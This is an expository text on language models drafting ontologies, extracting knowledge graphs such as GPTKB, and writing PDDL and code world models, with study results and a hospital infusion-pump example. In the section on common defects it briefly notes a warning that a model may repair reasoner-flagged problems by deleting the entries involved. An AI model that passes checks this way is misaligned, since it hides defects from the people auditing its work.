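"Volumetric pump", a pump that draws fluid from a bag, appears in neither question. The model would have added it from its training, and the expert has to decide whether the hospital needs it. The expert can check each indented line by reading it as a sentence, such as "every syringe pump is an infusion pump". For each relation, the model proposes a domain and a range, the classes its subjects and objects belong to. The domain of *serves* is infusion pump, and its range is patient.

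Models are better at collecting terms than at organising them. *CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark from the same Madrid group, tests nine models on competency questions with single prompts, repeated prompts and several cooperating agents. The models recovered terms more reliably than they modelled relations, built hierarchies or wrote rules. The NeOn-GPT drafts show the same weakness in the hierarchies:

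| Subject | Classes, expert ontology | Classes, four drafts | Levels, expert ontology | Levels, four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 138 | 51–267 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Chemical information | 349 | 32–163 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Environmental microbiology | 8,892 | 92–342 | 27 | 1–3 |
| Sewer networks | 115 | 110–141 | 4 | 2–4 |

In microbiology, the experts' classes are nested up to 27 levels deep, but no draft went deeper than three. Fathallah and colleagues attribute this to a general limitation of language models, but their prompts may be partly responsible, because one sample instruction in the paper specifies "three levels of subclassing". The models also worked mainly from a description of 150 words or less, while the experts could draw on the whole literature of their fields. The experts often placed a class under more than one parent, which the models seldom did.

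A draft can omit a great deal even when most of what it contains is right. Li and colleagues report a comparison by Doumanas and colleagues, who scored drafts of a search-and-rescue ontology against an expert version. About 88 percent of GPT-4's output matched the expert ontology, but it covered less than 19 percent of that ontology. The figures for Bard, an early Google chatbot, were 84 and 34.5 percent. Auditors who read a draft line by line will notice a false line more easily than a missing one.

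### Writing the rules

The hierarchy doesn't yet answer the question about two patients. For that the ontology needs a rule, which in logical notation is

InfusionPump ⊑ ≤ 1 serves.Patient

or, in words, "every infusion pump is one of the things that serve at most one patient". The language model translates the sentence into the notation, and the expert confirms that the sentence is true and that the translation means the same thing.

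NeOn-GPT's prompts are mostly less precise. They list properties that a relation can have and instruct the model to add each one where it makes sense. One such property is "functional", which means that each subject can have at most one object. Declaring *serves* functional would limit every pump to one patient, but it would also limit everything else that serves anyone. If a later editor recorded that a nurse serves Patient A and Patient B, a reasoner would conclude that the two patients were the same person.

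The models assigned some of these properties far too often. In its wine ontology, GPT-4o wrote 80 relations between things and declared 72 of them symmetric (true in both directions) and 72 reflexive (connecting everything to itself). The experts' ontology has 16 such relations, one of them symmetric and none reflexive. Fathallah and colleagues suspect that the model applied both properties in bulk. If *serves* were reflexive, every pump and drug would serve itself. Because the range of *serves* is patient, a reasoner would then conclude that every pump and drug is a patient. It would report a contradiction only if the ontology also stated that no pump or drug can be a patient.

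A rule can also imply more than its writer intended without making the ontology inconsistent. In *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to state that every famous actor plays a main character. If they define a famous actor as an actor who plays a main character, then every actor who plays a main character counts as famous. The researchers collected faulty rules from students' ontologies and asked four models to write correct versions. Claude Sonnet did best, with 79 percent correct, so even its rules needed checking one by one.

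Language models draft better ontologies when people set the vocabulary and structure in advance. Li and colleagues report that da Silva and colleagues had models turn descriptions of capabilities into ontology entries within a given schema. With a few examples in the prompt, the entries for complex capabilities were 90 to 100 percent complete.

### Reusing existing ontologies

A hospital can take its list of drugs from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, instead of creating its own. In NeOn-GPT, people do most of the work of reusing existing ontologies, and they do it before the model writes any formal code. Fathallah and colleagues had found that models invented classes and relations when they relied on their memory of existing ontologies, and followed instructions less well when the prompt contained large pieces of an ontology. Engineers therefore choose small, well-made fragments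 and give them to the model as examples.

Someone also has to decide which entries in two ontologies mean the same thing, such as whether one hospital's "syringe driver" is another's "syringe pump". The Madrid review reports widely varying results on this task. In a 2023 test by Norouzi and colleagues, the model with the best prompts found 92 percent of the true matches, but only 37 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. A Llama 2 system by Hertling and Paulheim scored 90 percent on a measure that combines both kinds of error.

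### One prompt or several, documents or memory

If an engineer asks for the ontology in stages rather than in a single prompt, an expert can correct the list of terms before the model builds a hierarchy on it. Some evidence suggests that smaller steps also help the model. Li and colleagues cite Saeedizade and Blomqvist, who gave GPT-4 one competency question at a time in a teaching exercise. The resulting ontologies passed up to 100 percent of the tests in several categories of question. Fathallah and colleagues did not compare the 16 NeOn-GPT drafts with single-prompt drafts, so we can't tell from them how much the stages contributed.

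The model can also work from documents instead of memory. Pan and colleagues, also in the Madrid review, had a model write competency questions for a database of research papers. About 36 percent of its questions matched the experts' questions when it could consult one carefully chosen paper, compared with about 5 percent without the paper. *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies*, by Lisena, Plu and colleagues, describes a pipeline that drafts entire ontologies from documents. It extracts things and relations from the text, defines them, arranges the classes under seven fixed headings such as "agent" and "process", and then adds rules. It produced 361 classes from four long corporate reports. The model produced too much detail from short extracts and missed concepts in long ones, so the researchers settled on about 50 pages at a time.

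For a hospital, pump manuals are a better source than a model's memory because a reviewer can look up the page behind a disputed rule. But a researcher who wants to know what the language model has learned about pumps should leave the manuals out, since a draft based on them could describe pumps accurately without reflecting the model's own knowledge.

Some systems divide the work among several roles. In *Automating agentic collaborative ontology engineering with role-playing simulation of LLM-powered agents*, Soularidis, Doumanas and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o play a knowledge engineer, a domain expert and a knowledge worker, who discuss the ontology until the model decides the ontology is finished. A person writes the opening prompt and evaluates the result but cannot intervene during the discussion. The roles can consult documents about the subject and about OWL, the ontology language.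 But GPT-4o plays all three roles, so if it has wrongly learned that patients can share a pump, the simulated engineer may make that mistake and the simulated domain expert may approve it.

### When the model replaces the expert

A model can also answer the questions that an engineer would normally ask an expert. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (2025), van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach interviewed two human experts and ChatGPT about the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Either a person or the model then turned the answers into an ontology. The researchers compared the results from all four combinations of interviewee and ontology builder, human or model, with a reference ontology they had built by hand.

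The interviews with ChatGPT were quicker and better organised, but human writers captured more of the interviews' content in their ontologies. The model's ontologies were more standardised but left a lot out. According to an unsigned online summary, *AI vs Human Knowledge Engineering*, 19 to 32 percent of the content in the model's ontologies did not come from the interviews. Most of it was apparently true, but an auditor would have no source to check it against.

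Van den Bent and colleagues, whose paper the journal *Semantic Web* rejected, conclude that a model should replace the expert and a person should write the ontology. The evidence for this is weak. The study covered two experts, one subject and one model, and a person partly wrote the supposedly machine-written ontologies, starting from the model's suggestions. The researchers ran their competency questions only on the reference ontology. They also found that the same prompt could produce differently structured ontologies on different runs. This is a reason for caution about NeOn-GPT too, because each of its 16 drafts comes from a single run.

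The choice of subject also favoured the model. Dungeons & Dragons is covered by published rulebooks and a huge amount of online discussion, so a language model's training data contains much of what an expert would say. Feigenbaum's lung physiologist supplied rules that no textbook contained, and a model trained on textbooks could not have supplied them. An experienced nurse probably knows things about pumps that no textbook contains either.

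### Common defects in machine drafts

After drafting, NeOn-GPT runs reasoners and other checking programs and asks the model to repair the problems they report. Seven of the 16 drafts contained contradictions before this stage and none did afterwards, but Fathallah and colleagues warn that a model may fix a problem by deleting the entries involved. Many defects cause no contradiction, so auditors need to know how to recognize them.

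Drafts sometimes confuse a kind of thing with an instance of it. Even the sample prompts for NeOn-GPT treat ibuprofen as a kind of compound but acetaminophen as an individual compound. Either choice can be reasonable, but mixing them means that a query for individual compounds will return acetaminophen and miss ibuprofen. Van den Bent and colleagues counted making "Fighter" a kind of character class, instead of an instance of one, as an error, but a reviewer objected that both were valid. Auditors should therefore focus more on whether a draft treats similar things, such as morphine and fentanyl, consistently than on which choice it makes.

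A draft that puts "syringe" under "syringe pump" confuses part-of with subclass-of. The mistake is obvious when someone reads the line as "every syringe is a syringe pump", but it is harder to spot in a long list, where the first sign may be an odd inherited property, such as a syringe with a battery. The catalogue of 19 defects by Lisena and colleagues has no separate entry for this mistake, but it includes classes with unsuitable parents, such as "asset protection" under "wrongdoing". Their software flagged about 8 percent of the classes in one machine-drafted ontology and 9 percent in another. These figures are rough because the researchers had not yet checked the flags by hand, and some are false alarms.

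Redundant relations are nearly as common. The same software flagged about 6 percent of relations and attributes as possible synonyms, including "has child" and "has children". Redundancy becomes apparent when a query misses facts stored under the other name. It can also leave a gap in a safety rule. Suppose a pump ontology has both *serves* and *is connected to*, and the one-patient rule covers only *serves*. Someone could then record that Pump 12 serves Patient A and is connected to Patient B, and the rule would not apply to the second fact.

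Rules that are too weak are the hardest defect to see, because each one is true. "Every infusion pump serves some patient" looks like the rule the hospital wanted, but it allows one pump to serve ten patients. Leaving out which classes can't overlap causes a similar problem. If someone enters "Pump 12, serves, morphine" by mistake, a reasoner will infer that morphine is a patient unless the ontology states that nothing can be both a drug and a patient. Auditors can find both defects by entering a fact that should be impossible and checking whether the reasoner reports a contradiction.

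Automatically adding such exclusions introduces new errors. If sibling classes seem fundamentally different, the pipeline that Lisena and colleagues tested declares that they can't overlap. In one of its ontologies, nothing can be both a market movement and a stock price movement, although a stock price movement is surely a kind of market movement.

### How much expert time this saves

Few studies have measured the time saved. The clearest figures in the Madrid review come from OntoGenix, a system in which engineers and domain experts refine a plan with a language model before it writes the ontology. Val-Calvo and colleagues tested it on six datasets and found that it cut development time by 8.2 to 58.3 percent. Fathallah and colleagues did not measure time, and people still had to prepare the descriptions, key terms, examples and fragments for every subject. The Dungeons & Dragons study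 saved time on interviews by not consulting an expert, so someone would have to spend part of that time checking the model's answers.

The OntoGenix figures cover producing an ontology, but not auditing it to the standard a pump controller would need. A language model is also likely to save the most effort in typing and formatting, which were never most of the work for Feigenbaum's group. *The illusionary goal of automating ontology development* argues that building an ontology takes more than translating text into logic, and that language models cannot replace an open process in which the people concerned take part. For example, a nurse may take a pump's "rate" to be the number on its screen, while an engineer may take it to be the flow that reaches the patient. The two differ when a line is partly blocked. A language model can write either definition in seconds, but the hospital's staff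 still have to agree on which one the controller should use.

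## Turning a language model's factual knowledge into a knowledge graph

The ontologies that NeOn-GPT drafts describe kinds of things. A language model has also learned many facts about particular things, such as where a certain engineer studied. Researchers can extract these facts into a knowledge graph by prompting the model systematically, which is called materialisation. This process uses no documents, so it is useful for finding out what the model itself has learned.

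### From fixed questions to crawling

Researchers first measured a model's factual knowledge with prepared questions. One well-known set is LAMA (Petroni and colleagues, 2019). *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAMA contains about 50,000 facts from existing knowledge graphs and question sets, rewritten as sentences with a gap to fill. A typical item would be "Vienna is the capital of ___".

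Such a test, like a set of competency questions, can only find knowledge that the tester thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this an availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. The term comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who used it for judging by whatever examples come to mind. The graph that Hu, Nguyen and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, has 84,000 statements about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. They found no relation for either in Wikidata, so a test built from Wikidata would have missed these statements.

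The forerunner of this work was LMCRAWL, a program that starts from a single name and gets both the relations and their objects from the model. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) ran it on GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. Given "Alan Turing", the program prompted GPT-3 for the relations that apply to him, such as "educated at", and then for the objects of each relation. It repeated the prompts with other names for Turing and other wordings of each relation, and kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it. The researchers also took questions that GPT-3 had got wrong and included them in the prompts as examples with the answer "Don't know".

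These precautions made the facts more reliable, but every entity required many calls to the model. Cohen and colleagues stopped two steps from each starting name, partly because of cost and partly because they worried that mistakes would multiply, since a wrong object becomes the subject of further prompts. The graphs for their 20 development names averaged about 70 facts each.

### The algorithm, run by hand

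GPTKB, a project led from TU Dresden, gets all the facts about an entity with one prompt. Its first two releases follow this procedure:

```
queue = [seed]
seen  = {seed}
graph = {}

while queue is not empty and the depth limit is not reached:
    s = remove the first name from queue
    for each triple (s, r, o) the model returns about s:
        add (s, r, o) to graph
        if o is a named entity and o is not in seen:
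            add o to seen
            add o to the end of queue

merge duplicate relations, classes and entities in graph
```

A named entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a person, a company or a film. The program adds new names to the end of the queue, so it processes everything one step from the seed before anything two steps away. This is called breadth-first search.

The seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" described the memex, a desk-sized machine for linking documents. Hu and colleagues chose him as a tribute. They argue that the choice hardly matters, because well-known entities are so densely connected that almost any of them leads to the rest.

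Public records from the second release, v1.5, show what the first two rounds produce. The table gives a selection from GPTKB's records for *Vannevar Bush* and *As We May Think*.

| Round | Subject | Relation and object | What the program does with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | birthDate, 1890-03-11 | Stores it as a plain value |
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | almaMater, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Adds it to the queue |
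| 1 | Vannevar Bush | knownFor, Memex | Adds it to the queue |
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | publishedIn, The Atlantic Monthly | Adds it to the queue |
| 1 | Vannevar Bush | notableWork, As We May Think | Adds it to the queue |
| 2 | As We May Think | author, Vannevar Bush | Stores the link; he has had his turn |
| 2 | As We May Think | publishedIn, The Atlantic Monthly | Stores the link; it is already in the queue |
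| 2 | As We May Think | reprintedIn, Life magazine | Adds it to the queue |
| 2 | As We May Think | notableIdea, memex | Adds it to the queue, although "Memex" is there already |

Round one puts more than 30 names in the queue. In round two, the program prompts the model about each of them, including the essay, and then queues Life magazine for round three. The procedure also needs a merging step because v1.5 links to "Memex" and "memex" as separate entities, as the last row shows.

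Without guidance on how many facts to return, models gave similar numbers for famous and obscure subjects, so the prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others. It also instructs the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. The check for named entities, which the language model also performs, became necessary after early runs drifted into translations and other facts about words.

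Suggesting a number of facts in the prompt may encourage padding. GPTKB's record for *Memex* has 69 statements, and about 50 of them are variations on the same idea, such as "a reference in the context of online education". The prompt for the third release, 2.0, suggests only 25 to 50 facts or more.

Because this method is restricted to named entities, it also would not produce the infusion pump ontology. "Infusion pump" is a kind of thing, so the model should return an empty list for it. A particular manufacturer's pump could have a record, but that record would probably not include the rule that a pump serves at most one patient. For the same reason, the method could not produce most of the common-sense axioms that Cyc's staff wrote.

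### Merging duplicates afterwards

The first run produced 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". To merge them, Hu and colleagues sorted the names by how often they occurred and compared each one with all the more frequent ones. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, scored how similar two names were in meaning. The program merged a relation r into its closest match if the score exceeded

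t(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f_max,

where f(r) is the number of times r occurs and f_max is the count for the most frequent relation. The program never let this threshold fall below 0.75 or rise above 0.95. If the most frequent relation occurs 3.1 million times, a relation that occurs 10,000 times needs a similarity of 0.86 to merge. For one that occurs 100 times the formula gives 0.43, which the program raises to 0.75. Rare names therefore merge easily, while common ones mostly stay separate. The procedure cut the relations to 567,000 and, applied to classes, reduced 103,000 to 4,715.

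Relations with similar names can have opposite meanings, however. Ghosh and colleagues found that v1.5, which merges in the same way, had combined "founder" with "founder of". The v1.5 record for Bush contains the triple "Vannevar Bush, developedBy, differential analyzer". This is backwards, because the differential analyzer was a mechanical computer that Bush built. The finished record doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 made the mistake itself or returned "developed", which the program then merged into "developedBy".

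The first release of GPTKB checked for duplicate entities only among people. It compared people with the same birth date and merged two of them if their names were similar enough and 30 percent of their triples matched exactly. It did not merge other duplicates, so the river Elbe has at least five records, three giving its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Before version 2.0, the city of Munich also had two records, *Munich* with 83 statements and *Munich, Bavaria* with 48.

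### Three releases

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process in *GPTKB v1.5* with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available that summer. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the method behind GPTKB 2.0, which used GPT-5.1 to supply the facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for most other decisions.

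| | First release (2024) | v1.5 (2025) | 2.0 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Classes | 4,715 | 32,000 | 67,000 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

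The cost per triple rose from about 0.0035 cents in the first release to 0.014 cents in v1.5 and 0.018 cents in 2.0. All three are far below the 1 to 15 cents per triple that Hu and colleagues cite from Paulheim for earlier automatic extraction. These costs don't include checking, and an automated check labeled about a fifth of the triples in v1.5 false. In 2024 Hu and colleagues guessed that a run with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, would cost about $825,000, assuming that a model's knowledge grows in proportion to its size. The GPT-4.1 run a year later cost less than 2 percent of that, so cost is no longer the obstacle it was for LMCRAWL.

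The table does not show which model holds the most factual knowledge. In the first run, the program prompted GPT-4o-mini on each of 5.8 million names and counted as entities only the half for which it got facts. The 2.0 run stopped after the program had prompted GPT-5.1 on roughly 1 million of its 1.6 million entities, so a longer run would have produced more triples. Individual records suggest that the later models are more accurate. In the first GPTKB release, the record for Vannevar Bush lists three children and a wife called Evelyn Bush. The v1.5 record correctly lists two sons and names his wife as Phoebe Clara Davis.

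### Telling entities apart during construction

The main change in 2.0 is that the program identifies which entity a name refers to while building the graph. Earlier releases used the name itself as the identifier. This causes problems when two things share a name, such as the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's 2005 film *Munich*, or when one thing has several names, such as New York City and the Big Apple.

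Merging afterwards can help with New York but not with Munich. If the program has only the string "Munich", it prompts the model about "Munich" once, gets facts about the city, and never prompts it about the film. Version 2.0 therefore gives each entity an identifier and a one-sentence description, and includes the description when it prompts for facts.

Suppose that the city is already in the graph and GPT-5.1 returns "Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich". Amalric is an actor. The program handles the new name as follows:

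1. GPT-5-mini decides whether the object is a named entity, using the whole triple as context. The string "01099", for instance, is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden but a band in a triple about a musician.
2. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini sees their descriptions and the triple, and chooses one of the five, "none" or "unsure". Here it should choose "none", because a city isn't an actor's notable work.
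3. GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity from the triple, identifying it as a film.
4. The program compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. If GPT-5-mini again finds no match, the film becomes a new entity.

The fourth step matters for very common names. The graph contains 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", and a search limited to five candidates could easily miss the right one. When Hu and colleagues removed this step in a smaller test, 22 of 100 merged names had further duplicates elsewhere in the graph.

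The triple for the Big Apple was "Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple". Emerald City is a nickname for Seattle, as GPTKB's *Emerald City* entry records, which explains the contrast. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that GPT-5-mini matched "The Big Apple" to New York City. The program then stored the nickname as an alias, one of the 84 names listed in GPTKB's *New York City* entry.

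Making these decisions during construction is slow because each one depends on those before it. If the program handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, before either was in the graph, it would find no match for either and create the city twice. Hu and colleagues estimate that handling all 38 million objects one at a time would have taken a year. Their program instead groups similar names that are waiting, processes the earliest in each group, and holds back the others until that one is in the graph. It lifts this restriction for names it has already handled more than 50 times.

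Hu and colleagues checked four kinds of decision by hand, with 100 cases of each:

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98 |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91 |
| Kept apart two entities with the same name | 100 |
| Kept apart entities with different names | 95 |

Pooling the rows in pairs gives a precision of 94.5 percent for merges and 97.5 percent for splits. The last row is the least certain, because the researchers looked for duplicates only among the 20 entities with the most similar names. They could have missed a duplicate with a very different name, such as a nickname.

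If the program had used names as identifiers, the same run would have produced 2.3 million entities, and a query for members of the eurozone would have returned 365 results. In 2.0 the query returns 30. The correct number is 21, and the excess is partly because the graph sometimes treats a country and its government as separate members.

Nine wrong merges in 100 can still cause visible errors. In GPTKB 2.0, the entry for Vannevar Bush lists his wife as Phoebe Clara Davis but links her name to Bush himself, so a program that follows the link would record him as his own spouse. Vannevar Morgan, the main character of the novel *The Fountains of Paradise*, also links to Bush. In the entry for *As We May Think*, six of the eight mentions filed under the essay are names for the memex. A wrongly merged name also isn't added to the queue as a separate entity, so the program never prompted GPT-5.1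 about Davis unless another triple introduced her correctly.

An auditor can at least trace these mistakes. The website shows the candidates for each decision and the one that GPT-5-mini chose. For the essay, the candidates included Bush himself and another of his works, and GPT-5-mini correctly chose "none". GPTKB's *Triple T9* (2026) documents how GPT-5-mini classified Bush's birth date as a plain value, which kept it out of the queue. But these records cover only how an entry came about. The graph has no references to outside sources, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for evidence of whether a fact is true.

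### What the graph of GPT-4.1 contains

Ghosh and colleagues examined v1.5 in detail. Its largest class is people, with about 1.2 million entries, or 19 percent of all entities, followed by films and companies, whereas the largest class in Wikidata is scholarly articles. They also asked ChatGPT how many individuals it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any.

They also compared ChatGPT's answers with the graph on gender. ChatGPT said it knew more males than females, which they marked as false because the graph has 196,000 statements with the value "female" and 168,000 with "male". The graph is weak support for that verdict, because it gives a gender for only about 22 percent of people. In the first release, "female" was also the more common value, but a count based on first names found more men. The count of stated values may therefore reflect whose gender the model tends to mention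 rather than whom it has facts about. In 2.0, about twice as many of the stated values are male as female.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the top levels of the taxonomy, the hierarchy the program sorted the classes into. It placed science, mathematics, technology and engineering on the same level as the humanities and the arts. But in a sample of 1,000 entities, 60 percent fell under the humanities and 24 percent under the arts, compared with 4 percent under technology, 1.3 percent under engineering and 0.2 percent under science. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the way the model organises knowledge doesn't match the knowledge it produces. The method probably explains much of the difference, because it collects people, films and books, which have names, and leaves out most general scientific knowledge, such as how the body clears morphine.

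English accounts for 91.5 percent of the content, as expected with English prompts. The rest clusters by language. Of the paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6 percent return to English, and for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew the figure is below 10 percent. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4.1 organises much of its non-English knowledge in separate clusters. Some of the separation may instead come from the graph, since v1.5 has no reliable way to match Japanese and English names for the same city. The 2.0 release won't show how much each explanation contributes, because its prompt accepts only English names in Latin script as entities.

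Some of the contents also give clues about how OpenAI trained the model. Deaths dated 2024 become rare from June onwards, which matches GPT-4.1's official training cutoff. The record for Bush includes the file name "Vannevar Bush signature.svg", and more than 32,000 triples give a file name for someone's signature, a detail that people writing a question set would be unlikely to include. Ghosh and colleagues think the model probably memorised these file names from Wikipedia or Wikidata.

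### Epistemic twins

The group behind GPTKB calls such a graph an "epistemic twin", meaning a symbolic copy of a model's knowledge that people can read and query. *Epistemic Twins* (2026), a preprint by Razniewski and colleagues, presents it as an alternative to benchmarks, which test chosen tasks, and mechanistic interpretability, which traces outputs back to particular weights. They argue that researchers using either of these established methods have to know what they are looking for.

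Once the graph exists, a single database query can replace thousands of prompts. An auditor could list every drug in the graph with the conditions the model links to it, and look for surprises. For people who don't know the query language, the 2.0 website has an agent that translates questions such as "What is Budapest known for?" into queries and shows the query it ran.

A twin could also help with the labelled map that Steven Byrnes wants for interpretability, because a graph extracted from the model is more likely than an ontology written by experts to include the model's false ideas. But the graph contains only what the model wrote when prompted, which may differ from what is inside the network.

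The word "twin" overstates how closely these graphs match the model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues describe the 2.0 release as an approximation of the model's factual beliefs, and the first release as a lower bound on what the model knows, because a better prompt might bring out more. The same prompt can also return different facts on different runs. The 2.0 release is not purely a copy of GPT-5.1, because GPT-5-mini decided which names referred to the same entity. For example, GPT-5.1 gave Phoebe Clara Davis as Bush's wife, and GPT-5-mini then matched her to Bush himself. An auditor who followed only the link would wrongly attribute the resulting claim to GPT-5.1. The graph keeps the original wording beside each link, so the auditor can avoid this mistake by reading both.

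## Drafting a world model that can be run or proved about

Unlike an ontology or a knowledge graph, a world model describes what changes when someone acts. It is a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. For example, when a nurse disconnects Pump 12, the pump stops serving Patient A and becomes free for someone else, and its syringe stops emptying.

A language model can act as that function if someone describes a situation and asks it what happens next. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained for this predict the next state correctly about 99 percent of the time in some structured text games. Alternatively, the language model can write the rules as a program that people can audit, and the program then makes the predictions.

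### Three formats

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Connecting a pump might look like this:

```
(:action connect
  :parameters (?p - pump ?x - patient)
  :precondition (free ?p)
  :effect (and (serves ?p ?x) (not (free ?p))))
```

Any fact that the effects don't mention stays the same. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, cannot use this action to connect one pump to two patients, because the pump is no longer free after the first connection. If a draft left out `(not (free ?p))`, the remaining lines would all look reasonable, but the planner could connect the same pump to every patient on the ward.

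Ordinary programs are better for quantities. A code world model is a world model written this way, usually in Python:

```
def next_state(s, action, value=None):
    s = dict(s)
    if action == "set_rate":
        s["rate"] = value
    elif action == "wait_hour":
        s["volume"] = max(0, s["volume"] - s["rate"])
    return s
```

If the volume starts at 50 millilitres, setting the rate to 10 and waiting five times brings it to zero. Working code world models also list the actions allowed in each state and report when a task is over and how well it went.

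A probabilistic program adds chance. In PRISM, a language for models that other programs can analyse, this line gives an open drug line a 1 percent chance of becoming blocked each hour:

```
[wait_hour] !blocked -> 0.99:(blocked'=false) + 0.01:(blocked'=true);
```

A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely such a model is to reach a given state. Here it would calculate the chance of a blockage within 24 hours as 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percent. If real lines have a 2 percent chance of blocking each hour, the true figure is about 38 percent.

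### The write-test-repair loop

Two systems from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, established the usual way of drafting code world models. As *ProDVI* (2026) describes them, WorldCoder builds up a Python program while interacting with an environment, and GIF-MCTS has a language model generate, improve or fix programs using tests and recorded play. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the method to two-player games at Google DeepMind. Their system works as follows:

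1. It plays five games with random legal moves and records every position, move and result.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, receives the written rules and the recordings and writes a Python program for the game.
3. Software turns each recorded move into tests. Given this position and this move, the program must return the recorded next position, the same legal moves and the same score.
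4. When a test fails, the error message goes back to Gemini with the program, and Gemini writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or Gemini has had 500 attempts.
5. A planner uses the finished program to choose moves. It simulates 1,000 continuations before each one.

Repairs can make a program worse, so the system keeps several versions. It tends to pick one that already passes most tests or has had few repairs as the next to repair.

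The loop worked quickly for the five games without hidden information, with Gemini needing between 2 and 17 attempts on average. Lehrach and colleagues then compared planning with the written program, planning with the game's true code, and asking Gemini directly for each move. Gemini had the same rules and recordings when it played directly, but no list of legal moves. The table combines 100 games as first player and 100 as second.

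| Game | Program's accuracy on fresh games | Wins against Gemini, of 200 | Of those, forfeits by Gemini | Wins–losses against the planner with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 100% | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |

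Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe give the best evidence for planning in a model written as a program, because Gemini almost always made legal moves in them and still lost 382 of 400 games. The backgammon and chess results mostly show that Gemini could not produce legal moves without a list of them, and newer models would presumably do better. Planning in the program matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, five of which had hidden information.

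In backgammon, the written program passed all its tests and predicted 99.93 percent of fresh transitions correctly, but the planner using it lost 185 of 200 games (last column). Lehrach and colleagues pass over this result and describe the planners using written code and true code as similarly good, which is fair for four of the games. The published figures don't identify the cause of the backgammon losses.

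A language model's draft can describe a domain accurately without predicting how the model itself will act in it. Gemini wrote a program for generalized chess that made no errors on fresh transitions, yet Gemini forfeited nearly every game when it chose the moves. Correcting a draft can take it further from the model's behaviour, as the nurse's correction to the pump ontology did.

In card games, the program also has to guess what the player can't see. Gemini writes an extra function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, and the tests check that this history would have produced what the player saw. The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 attempts, the program correctly predicted only about 75 percent of new transitions, probably because the scoring has so many stages. The guesses also became less reliable when the recordings left out the hidden information.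 In a bargaining game, the share of guesses consistent with what the player had seen fell from 100 to 67 percent on new games. The same problem arises on a ward, where the pump's log records an alarm but not the blockage that caused it, so a program could reproduce every alarm in the log and still be wrong about the causes.

### Drafting without recordings

Often there are no recordings, only a description. For this case, *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents. One searches the web for details missing from the description, and another writes the world model in PDDL or Python. To test the model, a third writes unit tests, and a fourth tries to complete tasks inside it and reports problems such as goals that no sequence of actions can reach. Every agent uses the same language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments), so a testing agent can share a misunderstanding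 with the agent that wrote the world model.

On 103 planning domains, a validator accepted 93.1 percent of the team's PDDL drafts, compared with 45.5 percent of those from a single prompt. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to the reference versions, which penalises both missing and extra elements, the accepted drafts scored 87 for the vocabulary of facts, but only 64 for preconditions (what an action requires) and 68 for effects (what it changes). Preconditions and effects are the main reason for writing a world model, and they were the weakest part of the drafts. In a separate test on 32 text games, about 90 percent of the programs ran, but a player could win only 15 percent of the games.

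Hu and colleagues also compared their system, Agent2World, with GIF-MCTS on 18 simulated control tasks. Where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the two systems' programs were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.4 percent. But a planner scored 0.83 with Agent2World's programs and 0.68 with GIF-MCTS's, on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is planning with the true environment. Equally accurate programs can make mistakes in different situations, and mistakes in some situations harm planning more. With continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, accuracy was only 36 percent.

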